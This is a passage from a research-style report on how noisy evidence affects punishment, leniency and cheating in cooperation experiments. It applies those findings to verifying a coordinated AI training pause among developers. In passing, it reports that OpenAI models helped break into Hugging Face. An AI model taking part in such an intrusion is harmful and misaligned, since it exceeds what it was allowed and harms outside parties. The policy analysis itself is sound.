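| Noisy | Strong | 16.04 | 23.48 | 6.0 | 4.5 |

Contributions rose with the severity of punishment whether or not the records were accurate. With accurate records, earnings rose too, but with noisy records they were lowest under regular punishment and higher when punishment was less or more severe. Earnings were no better in the second half of the game, so a longer game would probably not have raised them.

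The left side of the U is less certain than the right. The drop from 22.02 to 19.10 was statistically significant in a regression, but not when Ambrus and Greiner compared group averages. The evidence that regular punishment failed to help under noise is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

Under regular punishment, noise lowered earnings by about 4.6 points a round. Extra punishment accounted for 3.2 of these points and lower contributions for only 1.4. Regular punishment was also too weak to deter members from keeping their tokens. Keeping them gained a member 10 points, while members recorded as non-contributors lost about 6.7 points on average under regular punishment and about 10 under strong punishment.

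Groups could still have done well with this much noise. Suppose every member always contributed and spent exactly 2 points on anyone with a bad record. A member would lose 12 points for each bad record. Contributors would lose an average of 1.2 points a round and non-contributors 12, a difference just large enough to make contributing worthwhile. After paying for punishment, each member would earn 28.4 points a round, far more than any of the noisy groups averaged. But nobody has a selfish reason to pay for this punishment, and real participants didn't apply it consistently. They also punished members with good records, and did so more when records were noisy.

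### Punishing despite doubt

Contrary to their expectations, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) found in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* that people punished more when they trusted the evidence less. Their 192 participants in Bonn played ten rounds in groups of four and could contribute any number of their 20 tokens. Each member received a separate signal about every other member's contribution. The signal was right 100, 90 or 50 percent of the time, and otherwise showed a random wrong number. Monitoring was therefore private, unlike in Sydney.

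In the table, an occasion is one member's chance to punish one other member in one round. The figures for accurate signals without punishment come from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory.

| Signal accuracy | Punishment possible | Contribution (out of 20) | Occasions with punishment | Share of possible gain earned, rounds 1–5 | Share of possible gain earned, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
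| 100% | Yes | 16.8 | 12.8% | 42% | 69% |
| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 17.5% | 48% | 44% |
| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 25.2% | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | No | 8.8 | – | 54% | 34% |
| 100% | No | 9.2 | – | 55% | 37% |

When signals were 90 percent accurate, contributions were almost as high as with fully accurate signals. But earnings did not rise in the second half of the game, whereas they did with fully accurate signals, and they were not significantly higher than without punishment. Looking only at contributions would therefore understate the harm from a little noise. At 50 percent accuracy, groups that could punish earned significantly less than groups that couldn't, even though every member was free not to punish.

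Participants partly allowed for the noise. At 50 percent accuracy, their punishment rose only about a third as steeply with each token a member seemed to have held back. But they saw many more low reported contributions, because even someone who always gave all 20 tokens appeared to hold some back half the time. They also punished small apparent shortfalls more than participants with accurate signals did. Punishment was therefore frequent, mild and poorly targeted.

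### Cutting ties instead

Members of a group can sometimes punish someone by refusing to deal with them. Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks*, put 384 students in Singapore into networks of 12. In each round, participants made a single choice to cooperate or defect, which applied to everyone they were linked to. They could see each partner's last five moves. Some pairs also had the chance to cut a link or propose a new one, 9 percent of them each round in the slow version and 50 percent in the fast version. In half the networks, the computer reversed each intended move with a probability of 15 percent.

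These implementation errors reduced the share of all possible pairs that were linked and both meant to cooperate from 26 to 14 percent in slow networks and from 29 to 20 percent in fast ones. Total points earned per round fell from 56 to −20 in slow networks and from 96 to 21 in fast ones. Some of that loss came directly from reversed moves.

Here noise made people more lenient. In fast networks, they were significantly less likely to cut links to partners who had mostly defected, and more likely to propose links to such people. These effects were not significant in slow networks, perhaps because a participant who kept a bad partner might be stuck with them for a long time. In both kinds of network, participants were also less likely to defect in response to their partners' defections. Cooperators in fast networks no longer linked to one another more often than by chance, and participants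 with good records became about twice as likely to defect in both kinds of network.

Some of this leniency went well beyond what the evidence justified. A player who always means to cooperate will show two or three cooperative moves out of five about 16 percent of the time, so giving players with such records the benefit of the doubt is reasonable. Such a player will show one or no cooperative moves only about once in 450, yet participants became more lenient towards players with those records too.

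The Bonn and Singapore results conflict less than they seem to. In both experiments, people reacted less strongly to a given piece of bad evidence when evidence was noisy. Punishment still became more frequent in Bonn because the noise produced so many more bad signals. The penalties also differed, since cutting a link in Singapore ended a relationship that might still have been worth having, whereas a Bonn participant could spend 1 point to take 3 from someone and carry on as before.

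### How contributors respond to wrongful punishment

Punishment tends to make free riders contribute more and cooperators contribute less. In Bonn, each punishment point raised a below-average contributor's next contribution by about 0.7 tokens and lowered other members' by about 0.5. Grechenig and colleagues found no significant difference in these reactions between accurate and noisy signals, which suggests that people did not excuse punishment on the grounds that it might have been a mistake. Average and above-average contributors also cut their contributions faster under noise for reasons unrelated to the punishment they had just received.

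In Sydney, contributors did seem to excuse mistakes. Ambrus and Greiner estimate that, with noisy records and regular punishment, each point others spent on punishing a contributor with a correct record lowered that person's chance of contributing in the next round by about 10 percentage points. The drop was only about 2 percentage points when the record was false. The results may differ from Bonn's because of who could see the signal. Contributors in Sydney could presumably tell from the public record why the others had punished them, while participants in Bonn never learned whether a false signal was to blame.

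Wrongly punished members might also strike back. Neither experiment tests this well, because both shuffled the order or labels of group members every round, which made it hard to take revenge on a particular person.

### False alarms and missed detections

The Sydney records could produce only false alarms, and the Bonn signals mixed both kinds of error. In *Judicial error and cooperation*, Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2016) separated the two kinds, and had a computer impose the fines so that a punisher's motives played no part. Their 390 students in Copenhagen played in groups of five with 20 points each. Before any fine, a member earned 14 points more by keeping all 20 than by contributing them. The fine for keeping everything was 16 points in one version, which was enough to deter, and 12 in the other, which was not.

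Suppose the fine is 16 points and the error rate is 25 percent. If the errors are false alarms, a full contributor expects to lose 4 points in fines and a complete free rider 16. If they are missed detections, the contributor loses nothing and the free rider expects to lose 12. In theory, the two errors weaken deterrence equally, because either way contributing saves 12 points in fines, which is less than the 14 gained by keeping everything.

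The results largely agree. Without errors, the 16-point fine brought average contributions to 17.3 points. Error rates of 25 and 50 percent cut contributions by 23 to 42 percent across the two fines, and false alarms reduced them about as much as missed detections did. The exception was the 16-point fine with a 50 percent error rate, where contributions were 1.7 points higher with missed detections than with false alarms.

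False alarms still cost the group more, because contributors pay fines that deter nobody. In the example, each member loses an average of 4 points more than with missed detections. Participants in a study by Markussen and colleagues offered an average of 4.6 points in this case to have missed detections instead of false alarms. At a 50 percent error rate, the switch would have saved them 8 points, but they offered only 5.5. More of them thought false alarms were unfair, but they weren't willing to pay extra to avoid the unfairness.

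Participants also earned less under fines with errors than without fines, in all but one combination of fine, error rate and error type. The comparison is rather unfavorable to fines because it uses the first round of the game without them, when contributions were highest.

Other experiments found that false alarms affect behaviour slightly more than missed detections do. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) found that false alarms encouraged theft a little more, and attributed this to risk aversion. In a 2009 experiment by Dickson, Gordon and Huber, one participant decided whom to punish. Contributions fell faster with false alarms, but only because these punishers acted less often when they might punish an innocent member. Missed detections can be just as damaging if there are enough of them. Sousa (2010) found that punishment did not promote cooperation when enforcement was unlikely and free riding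 often went unpunished.

### Putting punishment to a vote

Requiring a vote might stop individuals from punishing out of spite or revenge. Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, tested this with 480 participants, who played 20 rounds in groups of five. Each had 50 points to keep or contribute, and in the noisy treatments one contribution in ten again appeared as none. Under individual punishment, a member could pay 5 points to take 15 from another. Under voting, a member lost 60 points if at least three of the other four voted to punish, and each of the four then paid 5. Under dictatorial punishment, the computer picked one of the four at random and applied that person's choice on behalf of all four.

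| Who decides | Contribution (out of 50), accurate records | Contribution (out of 50), noisy records | Net earnings, accurate records | Net earnings, noisy records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each individual | 23.3 | 18.8 | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| Majority vote | 36.8 | 27.6 | 65.2 | 58.0 |
| One random member | 27.6 | 21.0 | 49.6 | 45.9 |

With noisy records, individual punishment gained members almost nothing over the 50 points each would earn if nobody contributed or punished. Voting did clearly better, although it was the only arrangement under which noise significantly reduced contributions and earnings. The experiment had no treatment without punishment, so it can't show whether groups that vote using noisy records do better than groups that cannot punish.

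Voting worked mainly by protecting members with good records. When records were noisy, these members lost an average of 2.1 points a round under individual punishment but only 0.2 under voting. Free riders lost about the same under both. Contributors also gave less in the round after individuals punished them, but not after a majority or a dictator did. Dictators still punished so much that their groups earned the least, so members' acceptance of punishment was not enough to make an arrangement succeed.

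Voting protected members with false records much less, because all the voters saw the same record and made the same mistake. Counting these members, contributors lost an average of 2.0 points under voting and 3.4 under individual punishment, a difference that was not statistically significant. A vote should protect innocent members much better when each voter has separate evidence. If four voters each had an independent signal with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least three false alarms would be only about 0.4 percent.

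Earlier experiments with accurate information had mixed results on voting to punish. Ambrus and Greiner cite one by Casari and Luini in which earnings rose when at least two members had to agree on a punishment. In another, by Van Miltenburg and colleagues, groups that voted on punishment cooperated less than groups whose members punished individually. Participants in that experiment changed partners every round, so they may have had less to gain from disciplining one another.

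### A higher standard of proof

Grechenig and colleagues conclude that the law should demand strong evidence before anyone may punish, even if this sometimes means no punishment at all. They also argue against imposing small penalties as a compromise when evidence is weak, which is what their participants did. At 50 percent accuracy, their data support a ban on punishment, since groups without punishment earned 35.3 tokens a round and groups with it earned 31.2. At 90 percent, a ban would have made little difference to earnings.

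People do take the strength of evidence into account to some extent. In Baumann and Friehe's experiment, *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, participants judged whether to punish someone for taking another's money. The quality of the evidence affected how often they punished, but the size of the penalty and the harm done did not. In Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni's *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (2016), the popularity of handing punishment over to a central authority depended on how well group members could observe contributions and on whether cooperative members escaped punishment.

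None of these experiments tested a rule between a ban and complete freedom to punish, such as requiring two bad records in a row. In the Sydney game, such a rule would sharply reduce wrongful punishment. If all three members always contribute, at least one has a false record in 27 percent of rounds, but someone has a second false record in a row in only 3 percent. The rule would still catch a member who never contributed, though one round later. Like tit-for-two-tats, however, it would seldom punish a member who kept the tokens every other round.

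## Using noise as cover and exploiting lenient partners

If players know that a partner overlooks one bad signal, they can cheat once without being punished. If the partner always waits for two bad signals in a row before retaliating, they can cheat every other round. They can also blame noise, because any single defection could have been an accident. This objection to leniency is more serious when players gain more from such cheating and when more of them try it.

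### What alternating earns

The simplest way to exploit tit-for-two-tats (TF2T) is to alternate between defection and cooperation. Without errors, this never provokes retaliation. In the Harvard game at b/c = 4, the alternating player averages 7 points a round and the partner 2, while mutual cooperation would have given each of them 6.

Errors make alternating riskier, but it still earns more than TF2T against a TF2T partner. At an error rate of 1/8, an alternating player can expect 44.4 points a game, compared with 41.4 for a player who also uses TF2T. Alternating therefore gains the player 3 points but lowers the partner's expected score by 24, from 41.4 to 17.4. The temptation is greater when cooperation is worth less. Alternating earns 7 percent more than TF2T against this partner at b/c = 4, but 33 percent more at b/c = 2.

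A player who doesn't know the partner's strategy takes a bigger risk. The table gives expected points per game at b/c = 4 and an error rate of 1/8. The last row uses the mix of strategies that Fudenberg and colleagues estimated for that treatment.

| Partner's strategy | Player alternates | Player uses TF2T |
|---|---|---|
| TF2T | 44.4 | 41.4 |
| TFT | 26.4 | 35.8 |
| Grim with two strikes | 28.0 | 33.3 |
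| Always defect | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Estimated mix | 28.6 | 29.7 |

At every benefit-cost ratio in the experiment, alternating would have earned less than the best strategy in use. Stricter players therefore helped protect lenient ones by making alternating a poor strategy overall.

### One free defection at the start

A more cautious cheat defects only in the first round. Fudenberg and colleagues included strategies like this because some participants described them in the questionnaire. Others said they had cooperated first and then kept defecting, hoping their partner would blame the defections on errors.

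The next table gives the expected points per game, at an error rate of 1/8, for three strategies that open with a defection and for the best cooperative strategy in use.

| Strategy | b/c = 2 | b/c = 2.5 | b/c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best cooperative strategy in use | 9.03 | 14.72 | 29.67 |
| Defect first, then TFT | 9.19 | 14.66 | 28.76 |
| Defect first, then TF2T | 9.14 | 14.87 | 29.73 |
| Defect first, then grim with three strikes | 9.54 | 14.83 | 28.92 |

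The best cooperative strategy earned 5.3 percent less than the best exploitative one at b/c = 2, 0.9 percent less at 2.5 and 0.2 percent less at 4. Yet hardly anyone used the exploitative strategies, none of which had an estimated share above 5 percent in these three treatments. The estimates could miss people who cheated now and then without a fixed plan.

### Would better-paid or trained players exploit more?

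Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that participants passed up these strategies because the gains were small, because they were still learning, and because opening with a defection didn't fit their intuitions about how to cooperate.

The gains were small. Half a point a game at b/c = 2 is worth less than two cents, or about 20 cents over a whole session. The gains were also hard for participants to notice in their own earnings. Luck and the length of the game affect earnings so much that a player would probably need thousands of games to detect the difference, and participants played about eleven.

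The participants who always defected at b/c = 4 gave up almost 9 points a game. People who overlook a loss that large have not searched carefully for small advantages, so the rarity of exploitation is weak evidence that people are unwilling to exploit lenient partners.

The experiment did not vary pay or training. Higher stakes would make a 5 percent advantage worth looking for, and a company might employ people to look for it. Practice would probably help too, since programs trained over many games exploited weak opponents in the large tournament run by Knight and colleagues. Experienced players could also defect early to test their partners, then keep alternating only with those who did not retaliate. They would probably exploit leniency more than the Harvard participants did, especially when b/c is low.

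More exploitation would make leniency less profitable, but it would not necessarily end all cooperation. Fudenberg and colleagues found that at b/c = 4, defecting first and then playing grim with two strikes is itself an equilibrium. If everyone used this strategy, both players would defect in the first round and then cooperate until they had two bad rounds in a row.

### Hiding behind chance

A cheat can exploit doubt about what caused a bad outcome, as well as a partner's leniency. Several experiments test whether people behave more selfishly when they could blame a bad outcome on chance. In most of them the game is played only once, so players have no retaliation to fear, and an excuse protects only what others think of them or what they think of themselves.

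*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) used a dictator game in which one player, the dictator, chose between 5 for each player and a selfish split of 6 and 1. In one treatment, a computer picked an option at random if the dictator took too long, and the recipient never learned whether the dictator or the computer had chosen. The share of dictators who chose the selfish split was 26 percent without this excuse and 55 percent among the 22 who decided in time with it, according to figures in *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room* (van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues, 2010). Another seven dictators let the computer decide, although they had ample time to choose.

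In *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) varied how plausible the excuse was. Students at the University of Wisconsin, acting as dictators, divided $20 with a partner, and everyone in the room learned the result. With a known probability, the computer overrode the dictator's choice and gave the partner either $1 or $19. Observers couldn't tell whether the dictator or the computer was responsible.

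As the probability of an override rose from zero to 75 percent, the share of dictators who chose to give $1 rose from 3 to 48 percent, and the share who split the money equally fell from 69 to 34 percent. In a second group, overrides gave the partner either nothing or the full $20. Nobody in that group gave $1, but more dictators gave nothing as overrides became more likely. The dictators thus chose the selfish amount that chance could explain. Across both groups, this behaviour increased significantly as the probability rose to 25 percent and again to 50 percent, but not beyond, so chance could provide cover even when it was not the more likely explanation.

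*Wigglers and the Willing* tested a similar excuse on larger samples of 376 participants in Colombia and 274 in the United States. It reports that a sizable share of them exploited the excuse.

Trust games are closer to repeated cooperation, because the second player responds to something the first has done, but the evidence from them conflicts. In an experiment by Van der Weele and colleagues, the first player could send money, which the experimenters tripled, and the second could keep everything or return two thirds. Half of the 256 participants, in Frankfurt, played with the random timer. The excuse it provided made no detectable difference to how often second players returned money. It also made no difference in another game, in which the first player could take money and the second could pay to punish. The computer had to make only 2 of 256 decisions.

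Regner (2016), in *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room*, found the opposite in Jena. After a first player had trusted them, second players chose between the same two splits that Dana and colleagues used. Without an excuse, only 1 in 16 chose selfishly. With the timer, 8 of the 20 who decided in time chose selfishly, as did 6 of 16 when the computer overrode half of all decisions. Regner also describes an earlier experiment with Matthey that identified people who normally returned money. When these people could choose a version of the game in which the repayment might fail and they would keep the money, 40 percent took advantage of it.

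The Frankfurt experiment had many more second players than the Jena one, so its result deserves more weight. When the Jena players switched roles and played again, 3 of 16 chose selfishly without an excuse, which makes the contrast smaller. The payoffs may also explain some of the conflict between the two results. Second players in Jena earned 20 percent more by being selfish than by sharing, while those in Frankfurt earned 67 or 100 percent more. Perhaps players tempted by the larger gains took them whether or not they had an excuse.

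The closest evidence for repeated games is the Nottingham experiment by Arechar and colleagues, in which most messages about intentions were honest but most participants lied at least occasionally. Players in a repeated game have more reason to hide a defection than dictators do, because a believable excuse can prevent retaliation. But they also leave a record, and an excuse becomes less believable each time they use it.

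### Judging the whole record

A player can use that record to detect cheating that no single signal would prove. Suppose South receives one signal about North in each of 20 rounds, and each signal is wrong with probability 0.1. If North always cooperates, South can expect two bad signals. If North defects at random in a fifth of rounds, the probability of a bad signal in any round is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26,

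so South can expect about five. South accuses North if the number of bad signals reaches a threshold k. With p as the probability of a bad signal in each round, the chance of an accusation is

Σⱼ₌ₖ²⁰ C(20, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)²⁰⁻ʲ,

where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j rounds out of 20.

| Bad signals needed for an accusation | Honest partner accused | Cheat caught |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 92% |
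| 4 | 13% | 80% |
| 5 | 4% | 62% |
| 6 | 1% | 42% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 25% |

A threshold of five seems a reasonable compromise. It would also catch an alternating partner more than 99.9 percent of the time, since that partner produces about ten bad signals.

Counting a partner's bad signals separates honest partners from cheats better than waiting for two in a row, as TF2T does. Over 20 rounds, an honest partner has a 16 percent chance of at least one such pair, and the random cheat has a 67 percent chance. Punishing a partner after four bad signals in total catches more cheats and fewer honest partners. TF2T's mistakes do less harm, though, because its punishment can end after a single round.

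A longer record helps a great deal. With 100 rounds and a threshold of 17, South would accuse an honest partner 2 percent of the time and catch the cheat 99 percent of the time. But if each round is a month, collecting that record takes more than eight years.

Even a good test will accuse some honest partners. If one partner in ten is a cheat of this kind, only about six in ten of those accused at the threshold of five will be cheats. If South starts a new count after every 20 rounds, an honest partner has a 36 percent chance of being falsely accused at least once in ten reviews. South should therefore not end cooperation permanently after a single accusation.

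A limited penalty can be enough to deter defection. With the Harvard payoffs at b/c = 4, and if errors affect only the signals, a single defection saves North 2 points and raises its chance of an accusation from 4.3 to 10.7 percent, so deterring it takes a penalty of about 31 points. Defecting in all 20 rounds saves 40 points and makes an accusation almost certain, so deterring that takes about 42 points, the value of seven rounds of mutual cooperation. The larger penalty also deters any fixed number of defections in between. An honest partner would then lose an average of only 1.8 points out of 120 to false accusations.

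People don't always keep such records. Fudenberg and colleagues tested strategies that cooperate until the partner's share of defections passes a threshold, and found no significant use of them. But in the New York experiment with private signals, about a fifth of participants kept a running count of good and bad signals.

Players may do better than counting if the same disturbance affects the signals about both of them. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) designed a repeated game in which the two public signals are identical whenever the players choose the same action, and independent otherwise. Different signals then prove that the players acted differently. With a 10 percent error rate, a lone defection would produce different signals 82 percent of the time, and mutual cooperation would never produce them. Bao and colleagues compare this game with one in which the errors are always independent.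 They note that people in other settings may struggle to interpret correlated information correctly, so players might not notice what different signals reveal.

### What a count can't catch

Counting works poorly against a rare defection with a large gain. One defection in 20 rounds raises the chance of an accusation by only about 6 percentage points, so the penalty has to be about 16 times the gain to deter it. If the worst penalty available is ending cooperation, South can't deter a defection that gains North more than about a sixteenth of the value of future cooperation.

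Reacting to every bad signal would deter a large defection much more easily. A defection raises the chance of a bad signal in that round from 10 to 90 percent, so a penalty of 1.25 times the gain would be enough. But an honest partner has an 88 percent chance of at least one bad signal in 20 rounds, and a penalty large enough to deter a large defection would do serious harm if imposed by mistake. South could reserve this strict response for signals that suggest a large breach, if false alarms of that kind are rare.

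A cheat who knows the threshold can also stay below it. Suppose both sides see the signals, and after every 20 rounds South accuses North if it has counted five or more bad ones, then starts a new count. North can cooperate until even a bad signal in every remaining round would keep the total below five, and then defect in all of those rounds. If it has no bad signals after 16 rounds, for example, it can defect in the last four. North can defect about 2.3 times per 20 rounds on average this way, and its chance of being accused is still 4.3 percent, the same as an honest partner's.

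South can make this harder by choosing the review date at random or by keeping its signals private, so that North doesn't know how many bad signals South has seen. South could also review the latest 20 rounds after every round. North's defections would then stay on its record, leaving it less room to defect again. But false alarms would stay on the record too, so an honest partner with an unlucky run could be accused in several reviews in a row.

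## What AI developers can observe about a rival's pause, and how far the experiments apply

Real developers have neither the clear promise that North and South made nor the monthly signal they got about it. By early December 2026, the leading companies had endorsed slowing down together but had not agreed to a binding pause.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic once promised that, regardless of what its rivals did, it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). The policy's original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, required a temporary pause in training if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

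Anthropic ended that promise on 24 February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to a political climate hostile to regulation, safeguards that no company could build alone, and the difficulty of telling whether a model had passed a danger threshold. According to Semafor, one executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

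Commitments that depend on competitors replaced it. The July text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), applies the main ones to models that could replace the company's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

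These conditions are the opposite of leniency, because Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors applies only when the evidence is strong. If four competitors all had good safeguards, and the evidence about each had an independent 80 percent chance of being convincing, Anthropic would be convinced about all four only 41 percent of the time.

Two other companies had clauses about rivals in their 2025 policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided OpenAI confirmed that the risks had changed and announced the adjustment. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Both clauses let a company take fewer precautions if its rivals do, but neither commits it to pause if a rival pauses.

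The idea of a joint pause gained support during 2026. In June, Anthropic called for ways to verify one and said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. OpenAI argued for a different approach that week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But on 28 July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. It had 1,386 signatures by September. Nolan (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, and notes that the statement does not ask any company to slow down now.

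The companies themselves went further on 12 September, when the four biggest endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a standards body to test models before release. Amodei has since published a second essay on pacing, whose five principles for legislation include a speed limit to stop AI systems from taking over their own development (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

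### Signs that a rival is still training

A pause is hard to recognise from outside even when a company isn't trying to hide it. In August, Siegler (2026) wondered in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* whether a lull among the leading developers was a short break or something more. Government restrictions were another possible explanation. Nolan reports that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full rollout of a model. None of this shows whether either company had stopped training.

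Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that a security breach had forced the company to pause training. Outsiders learned of the pause because he mentioned it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes the pause as "at least partially done", and a rival would have had trouble finding out more.

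The table lists the main signs that a rival is or isn't training, and the error each is more likely to produce.

| Sign | Who can see it | More likely error | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use and construction | Mostly public, through satellite images and permits | False alarm | The same buildings serve users |
| Chip purchases | Suppliers know the details; company accounts show rough totals | False alarm | The same chips serve users |
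| Hiring | Mostly public | False alarm | A company that has paused still needs staff for products and safety |
| Releases | Public | Missed detection | A company can keep a new model for internal use |
| Published statements | Public | Missed detection | A cheat can publish the same statement |
| Staff who speak out | Public if they publish, private if they confide in a rival | Missed detection | Most staff stay silent whether or not there is a breach |
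| Outside evaluators | Private until they publish | Missed detection | They see only what their access covers |

Physical signs are the hardest to fake but among the hardest to interpret, because training and serving users put the same kinds of chips under heavy load in the same kinds of buildings. Some training consists largely of having a model generate trial answers, which is much the same work as answering users. Suppose a rival's data centres run at high power in 90 percent of months if the rival is training and 80 percent if it has paused. If South initially puts the chance of a breach at 10 percent, a month of high power raises that estimate only to 11 percent.

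A report from an insider could be far stronger evidence. If someone credible speaks out in 20 percent of months with a breach and 1 percent of months without one, a single report raises the chance of a breach from 10 to 69 percent, while a month of silence lowers it only to 8 percent. The laboratory games with equal error rates don't capture cases like this, where a report is strong enough to act on but silence is weak evidence.

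Staff may also hesitate to be named. On the day the statement appeared, 267 of its 1,134 signatories were anonymous, although their employers broadly supported it, according to a copy of the list made that day by a GitHub user (akrolsmir, 2026). Reporting an employer's secret training run would take more courage than signing the statement.

Releases provide clear evidence, but they come late. One of the OpenAI models that helped break into another company, Hugging Face, in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The public learned of it because of the breach.

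Late evidence weakens deterrence even if it is always correct. Suppose a rival can defect for L rounds before the other side responds with permanent defection. Cooperation then pays only if

δᴸ ≥ c/b.

With L = 1, this is the earlier condition for grim. At the Harvard continuation probability of 7/8, a threat of permanent defection deters cheating with a delay of up to ten rounds if b/c = 4, but only up to three if b/c = 1.5. If North and South's rounds are months and their benefit-cost ratio is low, North could profit from a run that stays hidden for four months.

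Most of these signs are public, which should help rivals know when to expect a response. But each company would combine them with its own contacts and guesses, so its overall judgment would remain private. That privacy may matter less than theory implies, since participants in the New York experiment cooperated about as much with private signals as with perfect ones.

### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

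More information about a rival isn't always helpful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that race once to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses how much precaution to take, from 0 to 1. The team whose capability minus precaution is highest wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's precaution.

Suppose two teams have capabilities that are random numbers between 0 and 1, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a precaution level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both know both capabilities, the weaker team takes no precautions and the stronger takes only as much as its lead allows. The average lead is 1/3, so the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent.

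The teams in the model never see each other's precautions and never meet again, so the model does not show that monitoring a pause would be dangerous. The model is about knowing a rival's capabilities, while monitoring a pause means finding out what the rival is doing. The same evidence can reveal both. A release may show that a rival kept training and also that it has nearly caught up. Anthropic's commitment to delay would then end, because it applies only while Anthropic has a clear lead.

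### The value of mutual restraint

The laboratory results apply only if each developer would rather everyone paused than everyone raced. The September endorsements suggest that the big companies would. OpenAI has also given something up by holding off on going public this year while it continues its safety efforts, according to Huamani and Chan. Experts outside the companies have long favoured pausing in some circumstances. In a survey described in *Coordinated Pausing*, 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

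Endorsing a slowdown takes little commitment, though, so it is weak evidence, and support for having the option to pause is weaker still. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, the July signatories were about 10 percent of Anthropic's workforce, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff, and almost nobody from Elon Musk's xAI signed. The Decoder points out that the signatories disagree among themselves. A company that is behind may also dislike a pause because it preserves the leader's advantage. If even one major developer prefers a general race to a general pause, seeing its rivals' actions more clearly won't make it stop. The replicated finding that people cooperate more when b/c rises would not apply to that developer, because mutual cooperation offers it no benefit.

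The companies may instead have less temptation to cheat than the prisoner's dilemma assumes. A developer might think racing alone is so dangerous that it would rather pause if the others do. In the Harvard payoffs, this would lower the lone defector's 8 points to, say, 5, less than the 6 from mutual cooperation. Pausing would then be better even in a single round if the chance that the rival pauses is more than two thirds. Signals would only need to show each developer that its rival is probably pausing, and leniency would be fairly safe.

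Anthropic's statements fit both descriptions. The company expects that it would pause if others verifiably did, but it calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous". Planning for the second description is safer, because an agreement that works when developers are tempted to defect will also work if they aren't.

### The number of rounds left

The same few companies have competed for years and expect to continue, which favours cooperation. But the race may end. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that many experts think an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, is plausible within two years. If each round is a six-month training run, that leaves only four rounds in two years.

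An expected length of four rounds corresponds to δ = 3/4. With errors in one move in eight, the largest share of bad signals that a generous TFT player can forgive then falls from 62 to 56 percent at b/c = 4 and from 24 to 11 percent at b/c = 2. Cooperation could survive, but counting bad signals over 20 rounds would be impossible, and waiting for two in a row could use up half the game. Tit-for-two-tats and three-strikes grim did well in games that lasted twice as long on average. Dividing the two years into months would not help much, because each month's signal would contain less evidence.

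A prize for finishing first makes cooperation harder. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which developers can cut corners to go faster, at the risk of a disaster that costs them the prize. Some developers play a version of TFT, starting safely and then copying the rival. Suppose cutting corners makes a developer 50 percent faster, and the prize is far larger than anything earned along the way. When the risk of disaster exceeds 33 percent, two developers do better if both are safe than if both cut corners. But the risk must exceed 78 percent before TFT players prevail over developers who always cut corners in the model's evolutionary process. Between those figures, retaliation comes too late, because the developer who cut corners first keeps its small lead and takes the whole prize.

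### The error rate

Participants at Harvard, New York and Tokyo knew how often the signals would be wrong. AI developers have no record of past pauses to estimate this from. They could learn something by testing their detection methods on data centres whose use they already know, but a rival trying to hide a training run would behave differently from one taking part in a test. The error rates in the experiments also stayed fixed, whereas a developer that cheats can try to make detection less likely.

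A sensible rule for accusing a partner could fail if it relies on a wrong estimate of how often signals are wrong. South might accuse North after at least five bad signals in 20 rounds, believing that one signal in ten is wrong. It would then expect to accuse an honest partner 4 percent of the time, but if three signals in ten are wrong, it would do so 76 percent of the time. Participants at Purdue had to judge the reliability of their evidence for themselves, so the steep fall in cooperation there is a better guide than the Harvard results.

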